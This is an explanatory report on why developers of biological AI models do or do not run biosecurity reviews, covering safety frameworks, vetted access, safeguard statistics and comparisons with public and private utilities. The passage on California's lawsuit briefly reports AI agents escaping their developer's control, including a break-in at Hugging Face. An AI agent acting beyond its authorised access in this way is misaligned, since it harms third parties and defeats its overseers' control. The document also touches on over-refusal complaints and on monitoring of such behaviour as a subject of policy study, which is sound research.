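Nabla and Isomorphic Labs, which both use AI to design drugs, give outsiders no access to their latest models, according to Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Teran thinks this may prevent some misuse but also makes it harder to know what the models can do, which complicates discussions about governing them. If either company skipped a biosecurity review, a journalist would have no way to notice. Isomorphic is Google DeepMind's sister company, so even a rich and famous owner doesn't guarantee that outsiders can see a model.

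### Tracing harm to a company

Newspapers can link a company to harm with less proof than a court would need. In July 2026, University of Cambridge researchers revealed that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, partly to design explosive devices, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. The press named the companies without any court having to decide whether a chatbot had caused an attack. But spreading the blame over five companies weakens the reputational penalty, because customers upset by the news have no obvious rival to switch to.

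A company that hosts its model can also catch misuse and take credit for doing so, but it cannot block people from using weights it has published. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked scientists who used its chatbot, Claude, "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

A small firm would have less to lose than a well-known one if investigators traced a designed toxin to its protein model, because most people would never have heard of the firm and its founders could start again under another name.

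### How governments, customers and staff react

Governments have reacted strongly to the large companies, though mostly over hacking. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with an order barring foreign nationals from using them. SecureBio says officials reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to comply because they feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards. The order thus penalized Anthropic for weak safeguards before any disaster had happened. The government has since lifted the restrictions on Anthropic. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

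However, the government did not reward Anthropic's candour. The company had warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. O'Brien reports that some of President Trump's allies then blamed the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the extra scrutiny. A biotechnology executive who followed the story could conclude that a company that tests its models and publishes the dangers is the first to face restrictions.

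In November, California sued OpenAI over incidents in which the company had lost control of its AI agents, including a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside assessors deep access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes this as a response to political pressure. The assessors will study whether models act against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's monitoring works. None of the assignments ITPro describes is about biology, so even a very public scandal may not lead to biosecurity review.

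Customers often discourage caution. People Teran interviewed said that safeguards on AI agents often block beneficial work. A scientist notices at once when a model refuses an ordinary question, but hardly anyone notices when it answers one it should have refused. Complaints therefore push a company towards looser safeguards unless an organization like SecureBio measures both kinds of error.

Employees are more likely than customers to know when a company skips a review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keep an anonymous channel for reporting breaches and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Such a channel would offer little protection at a ten-person start-up, where everyone could guess who had complained. Cases of investors penalizing a company for lacking a biosecurity review are hard to find.

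### Biology thresholds and vetted access

The largest AI companies have written rules about biology. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy named dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company would add if a model acquired them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

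Anthropic's 2026 version has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons:

- A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with potentially catastrophic results.
- It crosses the higher one if it could significantly help a more capable group, such as an expert-backed team with moderate resources, to make a new type of weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

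Anthropic has applied the safeguards for the lower threshold to relevant models since May 2025. These safeguards include classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Trusted users can get exemptions.

OpenAI has built a product around such exemptions. GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October 2026, has the same weights as OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), only the limits on its answers and who may use it differ. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, it refused 9.4% of questions, compared with 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. To get access, an organisation must show that it has a legitimate life sciences mission, a credible use for the model and control over who uses it. Customers must also have a qualified person check the model's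 output before using it in an experiment or publication.

OpenAI published its evaluations with the release. It counted each refusal on the knowledge test as a correct answer so that refusals would not lower its estimate of the model's knowledge. With this scoring, the model got 85%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of "high" biological capability. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also lists tests on predicting protein function and on how coronaviruses enter cells, which resemble the tasks of biological AI models. A small firm could publish similar results for its own model.

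Executives give several reasons for these measures. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that any improvement in health would bring the possibility of misuse. Amodei has said that drug companies already have procedures for handling dangerous materials, and that AI companies can "piggyback" on them. OpenAI argues that its most capable models should give defenders against biological threats an advantage, which requires controlling who gets access.

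Vetted access also has commercial value. By vetting its customers, OpenAI can sell drug makers answers that it would not give the public, and its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) announced that published prices would take effect on 5 October. This gives the company a reason to keep the safeguard, since abandoning it would put the product at risk, but also a temptation to approve doubtful customers. *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* describes sponsored access that OpenAI has offered to academic laboratories, but OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind-6 did not widen the eligibility rules.

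These frameworks were designed for frontier language models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general models can now design proteins using only reasoning and code. An internal research model matched or beat specialised models on many design tasks, though it was still weak at predicting complete protein structures. As more protein design moves to general models, more of it will come under the large companies' rules, but those rules will still not cover the specialised models that small firms already sell or give away.

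### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety. A shared body could help with a weakness of reputation as an incentive, which is that a careful company shares the blame for a careless rival's mistakes. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that a single "screw-up" would destroy any remaining public trust in science and medicine. If he is right, companies have a reason to help their rivals improve.

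The Frontier Model Forum's published work on biology consists mainly of joint guidance. In 2025 it issued papers on thresholds for biological risk and ways to reduce misuse. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines the use of biological AI models by AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. It warns that agents could help novices use tools that once required expertise, and help experts design worse threats. It recommends testing agents and biological tools together, because separate tests could miss the danger. The Forum promises to look for opportunities to share information, but it does not describe a joint programme for testing its members' models.

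The Forum also acknowledges that companies that build and deploy frontier AI cannot monitor the wider field of biological tools. They can monitor how their own agents use such tools, but a small firm whose customers never use those agents would not be subject to even this indirect scrutiny.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A voluntary promise works only if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had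 both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

Anthropic's new policy argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that the government had moved slowly on AI safety and that one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards.

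The post also used biology to show how hard it can be to measure a model's risk. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take long enough that better models appear before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but ambiguous results are unlikely to do so.

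Anthropic still promises to maintain the biology safeguards for its lower threshold, whatever its competitors do. For the higher threshold, it promises protections at least as strong, applied to a wider range of uses. It no longer commits to a tougher standard, under which a developer must argue convincingly that even well-resourced groups could not get catastrophic help, but recommends that standard to the whole industry.

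The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying some models, but only "highly capable" ones that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields important to international security. A model that helped a small team make a new pathogen might not meet this definition. The commitment also applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals or has strong evidence that they all have good safeguards.

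Critics disagree about how much the change matters. Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and they fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and a footnote already allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a promise the company would not follow in practice.

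In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI laboratories worthless. Anthropic put three further versions of the policy into effect by 26 May, according to its version history. Frequent revision can be sensible when the technology changes quickly, but it means outsiders have to keep checking what the company has promised.

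The example of the invented large company shows why reputation might support safeguards but not a pause. Skipping review would cost the company $5 million on average. If delaying a new model cost it 5% of its sales during the delay, or nearly $10 million a week, reputation would justify a review that fits into the release schedule but not one that delays the release by a week. This roughly fits the account of Anthropic, which says that it could add its current safeguards at a reasonable cost and that its old policy pushed it to develop them. Anthropic dropped the promise that might have stopped its work altogether.

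### Closing a model for profit

Many biotechnology companies keep their models private to protect their investment. Closed models are harder to misuse, so trade secrecy can prevent harm even when that isn't its purpose. But a company can keep a model secret without assessing whether it is dangerous.

Several of the organisations that Carter and Butchello interviewed weighed biosecurity alongside commercial interests, licences and norms about sharing data. The foundation that removed pathogen sequences from its datasets, for example, also screened the datasets for sequences that might be someone's intellectual property. Concern about intellectual property alone would not have led it to remove the pathogen sequences.

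Whom a company turns away is a better clue to its motives. A company protecting its secrets will refuse competitors, while a company worried about misuse must also refuse paying customers who can't explain why they need the model. AlphaFold 3's server was closed to commercial users, which suits a company that designs drugs. OpenAI requires GPT-Rosalind buyers to show a legitimate purpose, which is better evidence of caution even though OpenAI also profits from the sales.

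A company that keeps its models secret for profit may open them once secrecy stops being profitable. Teran reports that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, may be moving from open models to closed ones to focus on profit, and another company could move the other way. A start-up might publish its weights to attract customers, or because it is shutting down and wants its work to survive. A new owner may also have different priorities. The Chan-Zuckerberg Biohub, the non-profit that is helping to build an open collection of cell data, has bought EvolutionaryScale, the maker of ESM3. This does not mean that it will release anything dangerous, but an organisation with a different mission now decides who gets access to the company's models. If a model was not reviewed while it was secret, nobody will know whether it is safe to release.

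Paid design services fall between open and closed models. An interviewee told Teran that a growing number of companies sell biological design through hosted services, which keep the weights and data private. Carter and Butchello name Neurosnap, Rowan, Tamarind Bio and Levitate Bio as companies that offer biological tools with easy interfaces or extra services. They note that these platforms were not built to reduce biosecurity risks, although their access controls may reduce some of them. For instance, account and payment records could help investigators find a customer.

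A service that doesn't screen requests could also make misuse easier, since customers don't need powerful computers or much technical skill to use it. If the service runs a model that anyone can download, refusing a skilled customer achieves little, because that customer could run the model without the service. Screening matters most when the company is the only one with a dangerous model.

Trade secrecy prevents outsiders from telling a harmless private model from a dangerous one, and from learning from a company's mistakes. A company could let independent testers examine its model under a confidentiality agreement and publish only their conclusions about biosecurity, which would protect the weights and most of the commercial secrets. Secrecy may become less effective over time. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may increasingly be able to reproduce some functions of restricted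 tools from published papers and open software.

### Do buyers ask for biosecurity review?

Customers could do a lot to change these incentives. If a drug company refused to license any protein model without a biosecurity review, even a start-up unknown to the press would have a reason to get one. A $1 million contract that depended on a review would bring in five times the review's $200,000 cost, before the start-up's other expenses.

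There is little sign that buyers make biosecurity review a condition of purchase. Neither Carter and Butchello's case studies nor Teran's scan describes one who did. Contracts are usually private, so some buyers may ask for a review without announcing it. But drug companies have more pressing concerns, such as whether the designs work and whether the seller will keep their research confidential. Concern for confidentiality could even work against safety, because a company that hosts a model and monitors requests for signs of misuse may also see what a customer is developing.

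The seller of GPT-Rosalind sets conditions that buyers must meet, including vetting. Early customers included Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific. Their acceptance of vetting suggests that drug companies will tolerate biosecurity conditions for a model they want, though it doesn't show that they would pay more for a safer one.

Governments could be more demanding buyers, since they care about attacks on the public. SecureBio proposes that the US government require independent biological evaluations of any model it buys or deploys, and give some liability protection to developers that submit to testing and fix the risks. The proposal suggests that no such requirement yet exists across the government. A June 2026 executive order created a process for officials to examine the most advanced AI systems for up to 30 days before release, but it describes companies' participation as voluntary.

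Buyers would also need an easy way to recognise a good review. Virginia has told a state commission to study a system in which expert bodies would check AI models against safety benchmarks and give a seal to those that pass. A purchasing officer who knows nothing about virology could ask for the seal. The seal's value for biological AI models would depend on whether the benchmarks tested what the models can do with viruses and toxins, and whether the expert bodies were willing to refuse a paying applicant.

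## Which developers have reviewed their models before release

Customers, funders and journalists could more easily press for biosecurity review if they knew which developers already do it. The largest public count comes from Epoch AI, which built its 2026 database of 1,196 models for Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. Frontier language models do far better in it than other models. A few large companies make the frontier language models, but the data don't support the conclusion that companies are more careful than universities.

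### How Epoch AI built the database

Epoch AI's researchers found about 34,000 candidate papers by searching two indexes of academic papers, SemanticScholar and OpenAlex, and ChemRxiv, a chemistry preprint site. GPT-5-mini, a small language model, used each paper's title and abstract to mark its relevance as yes, no or maybe. The researchers kept the maybes because losing a relevant paper would be worse than screening an irrelevant one. After a second machine screening, of the full texts, another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, extracted facts about each biology model, including its training data and any safeguards. The researchers also added well-known models by hand. They left out 165 papers that they would have had to buy individually.

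Annotators reviewed the 72 notable models by hand and checked every entry in which Gemini listed a safeguard. Checking those entries removes safeguards that Gemini reported wrongly but doesn't find ones it missed, so the count for the 1,124 less prominent models may be slightly low. Companies are far more common among the notable models, so such an undercount would make them look slightly better than they are.

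Epoch AI told Gemini to record a safeguard only if the paper described a concrete action, such as removing dangerous pathogens from the training data. Statements that the benefits outweighed the risks and promises to act responsibly did not count. The safeguard totals therefore don't distinguish groups that discussed the risks at length but reported no concrete action from groups that never considered them.

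Nearly half of the models are for protein engineering or designing small molecules, such as drugs. Tools for modifying genes and genomes make up about 13%. General-purpose models, which include frontier language models, ESM3 and Evo 2, also make up about 13%. Fewer models predict the properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads, though these models are among the most relevant to biosecurity.

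Universities built the most models, followed by research institutes and then companies. Most of the models came from the United States and China. Of the 865 models with known organisations, 29% came from partners in more than one country, so sorting models by developer involves some judgement.

About 58% of the models come with the code needed to run them, and 23% have open weights. Only 3.8% are available solely through a hosted interface.

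### Rates of review and safeguards

Epoch AI found a documented risk assessment for 2.5% of the models, a risk-related evaluation for 2.3% and at least one safeguard for 3.2%. Among frontier language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. The counts in the table are calculated from these and other published percentages, which are consistent with a total of 22 frontier language models.

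| Practice | All 1,196 models | Frontier language models (about 22) | Other models (about 1,174) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented risk assessment | 2.5%, or about 30 | About 18 | About 12 |
| Risk-related evaluation | 2.3%, or about 28 | About 19 | About 9 |
| Any safeguard | 3.2%, or about 38 | About 21 | About 17 |

Only about one in 100 of the other models has a documented risk assessment. Epoch AI calls assessments and evaluations standard practice for frontier language models, citing GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro as examples. Outside that group, it says the developers of Evo 2 and of Google's AI Co-Scientist, a research assistant, have adopted similar practices.

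The two groups also use different safeguards. About 20 of the 21 frontier language models with safeguards filter requests or answers during use, and about 13 restrict access. Of the 17 other models, about 11 have safety measures added after training, six had dangerous sequences removed from their training data, and one filters requests or answers during use.

Even 17 may be too high a count for biological AI models, because the database includes research agents, which plan or carry out research and often run on a language model. Epoch AI's examples of safety measures added after training include teaching a model to refuse requests and giving it safety instructions. These measures suit a conversational system better than one that outputs a protein structure, so some of the 11 are probably agents.

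Safeguards are also a poor sign of whether a developer did a biosecurity review, since some exist only to protect trade secrets and a careful review may find that a model needs none. The figures for assessments and evaluations better indicate which developers reviewed their models, though they don't record whether the assessors could have stopped the release.

Both non-profit and commercial developers have excluded dangerous data from training: Arc, a non-profit, did so for Evo 2, and EvolutionaryScale, then a company, did so for the open version of ESM3. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, questioned how well such exclusion lasts once the weights are open.

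### Why the gap does not show that companies are more careful

Millions of people use the frontier language models, governments watch them closely, and their developers have published safety frameworks with biology thresholds. None of this applies to a protein model from a small biotechnology firm, so a fair test of the "company effect" would compare that firm with a university group that builds a similar model.

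Suppose, purely for illustration, that companies made 100 of the 1,174 other models and that universities and institutes made the remaining 1,074. The published percentages would fit either of these divisions of the 17 models with safeguards:

| Invented division | Companies' biological models | Universities' and institutes' models | All company models, including frontier language models |
|---|---|---|---|
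| Companies made one of the 17 | 1 of 100 (1%) | 16 of 1,074 (1.5%) | 22 of 122 (18%) |
| Companies made five of the 17 | 5 of 100 (5%) | 12 of 1,074 (1.1%) | 26 of 122 (21%) |

In the top row, companies protect their biological models less often than universities do, but the combined figure makes them look 12 times as careful. The published data can't distinguish this case from the one below it, where companies really do protect their models more often.

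The 22 frontier language models also represent fewer than 22 separate decisions. Once a company adopts a safety policy, it applies it to each new version, so the 95% rate mostly reflects the choices of a handful of companies. If two of them dropped their policies, the rate could fall sharply within a year.

Universities also build many harmless models, and skipping a full review of those can be good judgement. If one in 50 of the 1,174 other models were risky enough to need a full review, that would be about 23 models. The 12 documented risk assessments could cover anywhere from none to about half of them.

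Documentation is also a poor measure of diligence. The researchers looked for papers that introduce models, and a scientist who consults a biosecurity expert may never mention it in the paper. Carter and Butchello's national laboratory, which sorted its biodefence tools into access tiers after consulting experts, could easily be missing from the count. Frontier companies publish long documents about each model's safety, and California now requires some of them to report on new releases. A short paragraph in one of those documents could count as much in the database as months of testing.

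Epoch AI has limited information about the models that companies keep in-house, which could bias the comparison in either direction. A company that never releases its model has less need for a pre-release review, but a company that sells designs from an unreviewed private model would clearly be careless, and a search of papers would not reveal this.

Epoch AI withholds the safeguard data from its public database, but researchers with a legitimate interest can ask for them. This is understandable, because a list of capable models without safeguards would help someone looking for one. But there is no public breakdown of safeguards by type of developer, and no public rate for government laboratories. Publishing totals for universities, institutes, companies and government laboratories would reveal much less than the list. With only 17 models, though, some readers might be able to guess which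 ones the totals included.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would start with models that pose similar risks. Researchers could take every model released in the same two years that predicts viral transmissibility or immune escape, and have biologists rate each model's capabilities without knowing who built it. The researchers would then ask each developer for evidence of the five features of a careful review, such as dated test results and the names of the people who could have stopped the release. Developers could supply this evidence in confidence.

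The researchers would also need to find models that developers held back. If a university tests a model, finds it dangerous and never releases it, a list of released models leaves out that cautious decision. Such omissions would bias the result against whichever kind of developer holds back the most models.

The number of models would limit the size of difference the comparison could detect. If 5% of companies' models and 1% of universities' models had a review, the researchers would need about 280 of each kind for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Companies probably have fewer than 280 risky models. But the gap might be larger among risky models, and if the rates were 40% and 10%, about 30 of each kind would be enough. These calculations treat the decision to review each model as independent, so ten models from one developer should count as far fewer than ten.

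### The Global Risk Index

The comparison also needs ratings of how dangerous each model is. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research organisation RAND Europe published such ratings in September 2025 as the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. Epoch AI adapted the categories in its database from the index.

For *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), researchers found 1,131 tools made in 76 countries, across eight categories that included protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They selected 57 of the most advanced, from 24 countries, and gave each a single score based on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. Most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research.

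Zakaria reports that 23% of the finalists fell into the highest group, "recommended action", and another 26% into "consider action". The remaining 51% needed no immediate action. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as "Red" and 15 as "Amber". Several of the Red tools had functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

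The 23% covers only leading tools chosen for close examination, so it is not an estimate for the whole field. The 13 tools are about 1% of the 1,131, but the team did not score 1,074 of them, and some of those may also be dangerous.

*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a set of notes on the International AI Safety Report 2026, reports that eight of the 13 high-risk tools (61.5%) are fully open source. The notes also describe most biological AI tools as open-weight, whereas Epoch AI found open weights for only 23% of the models it examined. Part of the difference may be because Epoch AI counted weights as open only if the model's paper said they were.

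The same notes report that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Villalobos and Atanasov, who expanded Epoch AI's earlier dataset in 2025, reported safeguards for fewer than 3% of a little over 360 models, so the two figures may rest on the same data. They found that the most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards. Both came from companies, but any developer has more reason to take care with a more capable model.

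According to Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues' *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the Index does not disclose its finalists, so a reader can't tell whether the 13 Red tools came mainly from universities, companies or government laboratories. Even if the tools were named, 28 Red and Amber tools divided among several kinds of developer would be too few to detect anything but a very large difference in how often each kind reviews its models before release.

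Steph Guerra of RAND, lead author on a 2026 plan for guarding against AI-assisted bioweapons, discussed access to biological tools and data, rather than review, in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). She said many tools and data from drug and biotechnology companies are proprietary, so access is already restricted. She was more worried about open-source tools and data, including those from academia and research institutes. If she is right, universities release more of the dangerous models, but their reviews could still be at least as good as those of companies that keep models closed for profit.

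RAND is building an observatory to keep the ratings up to date, with summaries for the public and detailed assessments for trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that estimates a model's risk from characteristics the developer enters. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate. A government with the detailed ratings could request Epoch AI's safeguard data and see which developers of high-risk tools had taken precautions. The two datasets cover somewhat different periods and methods, but matching them would come closer to a fair comparison than any published figure.

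### Chinese developers

China is one of the two largest sources of models in Epoch AI's database, but there is little public evidence about how Chinese developers review their models. Epoch AI has not published safeguard rates by country. One of the largest models it mentions is xTrimo, a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap with 100 billion parameters, two and a half times as many as Evo 2.

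Most available comparisons concern language models. BlueDot Impact (2025), an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, reported that Chinese language models complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American ones. Such results depend heavily on how testers phrase their requests, and these figures describe the models of 2025. They also don't show whether Chinese developers of protein models consult biosecurity experts before posting the weights.

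Safeguards on biological AI models are so rare everywhere that the difference between countries can't be very large in absolute terms. If Chinese developers had made none of the 17 models with safeguards and 40% of the 1,174 others, still only 2.4% of the models from the rest of the world would have safeguards.

### EvolutionaryScale before and after Biohub

The scientists who made ESM3 have released models under two kinds of owner, which allows a different kind of comparison. Their original employer, EvolutionaryScale, was a public benefit company, a for-profit firm with a formal commitment to a public purpose. In November 2025 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, bought it for an undisclosed sum, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025). Biohub announced in *Launching the first large-scale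 scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology* that the team had joined it and that EvolutionaryScale's co-founder, Alex Rives, had become its head of science.

The company EvolutionaryScale excluded data from the open version of ESM3 and limited access to some of its largest models. In December 2024, it introduced ESMC, a model that represents proteins in a form other software can use. It published the weights of the two smaller versions but offered the 6-billion-parameter version only through hosted services.

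On 27 May 2026 Biohub released the weights of a 6-billion-parameter version of ESMC, together with ESMFold2, which predicts protein structures and helps design new proteins. Biohub (2026) also published an atlas of 6.8 billion protein sequences. Biohub cited open science as its reason for making everything free and did not mention biosecurity in the release. Scientific American reported that outside scientists were impressed, especially by the decision to make ESMFold2 fully open source.

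Biohub says on the download page for *ESMFold2* that a safety team assesses models before release and assessed this one. On the page for *ESMC 6B*, it adds that staff tested how far the model helped with "specific misuse-relevant functional tasks", with details in an appendix to the scientific paper. Biohub says these assessments informed its decision to publish the code and weights.

The page for ESMC lists the sources of its training data but mentions no excluded sequences. Biohub may still have excluded some, but EvolutionaryScale's exclusions received attention. Biohub's free hosted service blocks keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins, though anyone who downloads the weights can avoid these blocks.

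The move from company to non-profit brought more openness without ending biosecurity review. On paper, Biohub's review resembles a careful one in several ways, because it came before release, included tests and left a record. Its main weakness is its lack of independence, since the people who describe it work for the organisation that wanted to publish. It is also unclear what result would have led Biohub to keep the weights private.

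The change of owner may not explain the change in access. Almost two years of progress separate ESM3 from ESMFold2, and by 2026 a commercial owner might also have decided that protein models of this kind were safe to open. The models also do different jobs, so data worth excluding from one might matter less in another. The law changed too. ESMC took about 2.4 × 10^23 computing operations to train, which is above the reporting threshold in President Biden's order, but that order no longer applied by 2026.

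ESMFold2 is also a stronger design tool than its predecessors. Biohub's scientists used it to design small proteins against five targets in cancer and immunology, and 36% to 88% of the compact designs bound their targets in laboratory tests. Such proteins could become medicines. But a team that reviews a much more capable model only as thoroughly as its last one has become less careful relative to the possible harm.

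EvolutionaryScale had investors who expected a return, so it had a commercial reason to keep its largest models on paid services. Biohub has wealthy founders and a mission to give tools to every scientist. Unlike most university laboratories and many small companies, it can afford a safety team. Biohub's conduct may therefore reflect its funding more than its status as a non-profit.

Jassi Pannu, who told Congress that developers were releasing biological models without basic safety assessments, co-wrote Biohub's paper on the new models. Few developers have that kind of expertise. But she shares credit for the paper, so her involvement doesn't make the review independent. Because the weights are public, an outside group could repeat Biohub's tests without its permission, but only after the release.

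## Public and private operators of other hazardous facilities

Too few biological AI models have documented reviews to tell which kind of developer is more careful. But governments, companies and non-profits have run other dangerous operations under the same rules for decades, and researchers have compared their records.

Cities and companies that run water systems must meet the same limit on arsenic, and the state records their violations. A difference between their records is therefore some evidence of how public and private owners respond to rules and penalties, but not of whether a professor will have a protein model checked before posting it.

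Whether a facility is public or private can depend on its condition. A city may be left running an old pipe network that no company wants to buy, and its poor record would then reflect the pipes as much as the owner. Studies that follow the same facility before and after a sale handle this problem better than studies that compare different facilities. Both kinds of study mostly count ordinary failures, whereas biosecurity review is meant to prevent a very rare catastrophe.

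### Clean air and drinking water

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) makes the broadest comparison of public and private operators. For the Clean Air Act, it uses federal records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals, which often have boilers or other large sources of pollution. Governments owned about 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it uses records from 2010 to 2013 on the 4,277 water systems that served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of these systems.

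The study estimated the effect of public ownership after allowing for factors such as the state, year, the facility's earlier violations, and local poverty and unemployment.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any clean-air violation in a year | About 9% more common | Yes |
| High-priority clean-air violation | About 20% more common | Yes |
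| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking-water monitoring and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for a clean-air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Fine for a clean-air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a drinking-water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gaps to differences in how hard it is for each kind of manager to comply and how much violations hurt them. A company can often pass the price of a new filter on to its customers, but the head of a city water department has to persuade elected officials to raise rates or find the money elsewhere. Penalties are also less of a threat to the city, because a fine takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and the regulator can't credibly threaten to close the only water supply in town. Public bodies also have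 political allies. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that broke environmental law, Congress exempted the dam.

The data fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because nobody measured how politically damaging a rate increase or a fine would be. The clean-air gap also shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the comparison included every kind of large polluter instead of only power plants and hospitals. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

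Most of the public owners in the study were local. They ran 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the 3,797 public water systems, while the federal government ran only 15 of the power plants. The results therefore apply more to town water departments than to facilities like Los Alamos.

### Missed water samples

A water system can break the law by supplying contaminated water or by failing to test it. A missed test is the closest parallel in this research to a skipped biosecurity review, and the studies disagree about whether public or private systems miss more tests.

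Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, linked more than two million violation records to the characteristics of water systems. Public systems exceeded contamination limits and broke treatment rules significantly more often, but private systems had more monitoring and reporting violations. Konisky and Teodoro found the opposite for monitoring. The difference may come from small systems, which Konisky and Teodoro left out, or from Fu, Liu and Swallow's controls for each municipality. Errors in the Environmental Protection Agency data that both studies used could also contribute. GAO's *Private Water Utilities* recommended that the agency define its ownership categories and then verify and correct the data.

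Fu and colleagues suspect that some private water systems skip tests on purpose. A missed sample usually costs little to correct, whereas one that shows contamination may require replacing pipes. They found that a substantial number of private systems with monitoring violations had missed a required sample and never submitted it. States issued administrative orders for 8.8% of contamination violations but only 4.0% of monitoring violations.

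The same temptation could arise with biological AI. Suppose a company faces an expected penalty of $250,000 for skipping a $200,000 review. It thinks there is a one in ten chance that the review will reveal a danger, in which case withholding the model would cost it $3 million in sales. The expected cost of doing the review and withholding the model if it proves dangerous is $500,000, so the company would save money by skipping the review and accepting the penalty. To deter the companies with the most to hide, the penalty for a missing review would have to reflect the cost of a bad result as well as the cost of the review.

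City water systems did better under private ownership in *Privatization and Quality*, a working paper by Sorensen Montoya (2024). It tracked systems that were sold to companies in four states and compared them with similar systems that stayed public. Privatization led to about 1.4 fewer violations. It also lowered an index of regulated contaminants by 20% and an index of those that threaten health immediately by 30%. The contaminant results are more persuasive than the violation count, because an owner can't improve measured water quality merely by filing reports on time.

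The sample averaged only 1.17 violations, so the systems that cities sold would probably have done worse than average without a sale, and their new owners may have had an unusual amount to fix. Sorensen Montoya also notes that water companies are often larger than the cities' own systems and can call on more experts, and that private systems tend to charge more. Some of the improvement might therefore come from size and money, which probably also allow Biohub to employ a safety team but which a ten-person biotechnology firm lacks.

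### Nuclear reactors after deregulation

Starting in the late 1990s, about half of American commercial nuclear reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies that sold power on an open market. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the rest over the same period, a difference-in-differences design that removes industry-wide trends.

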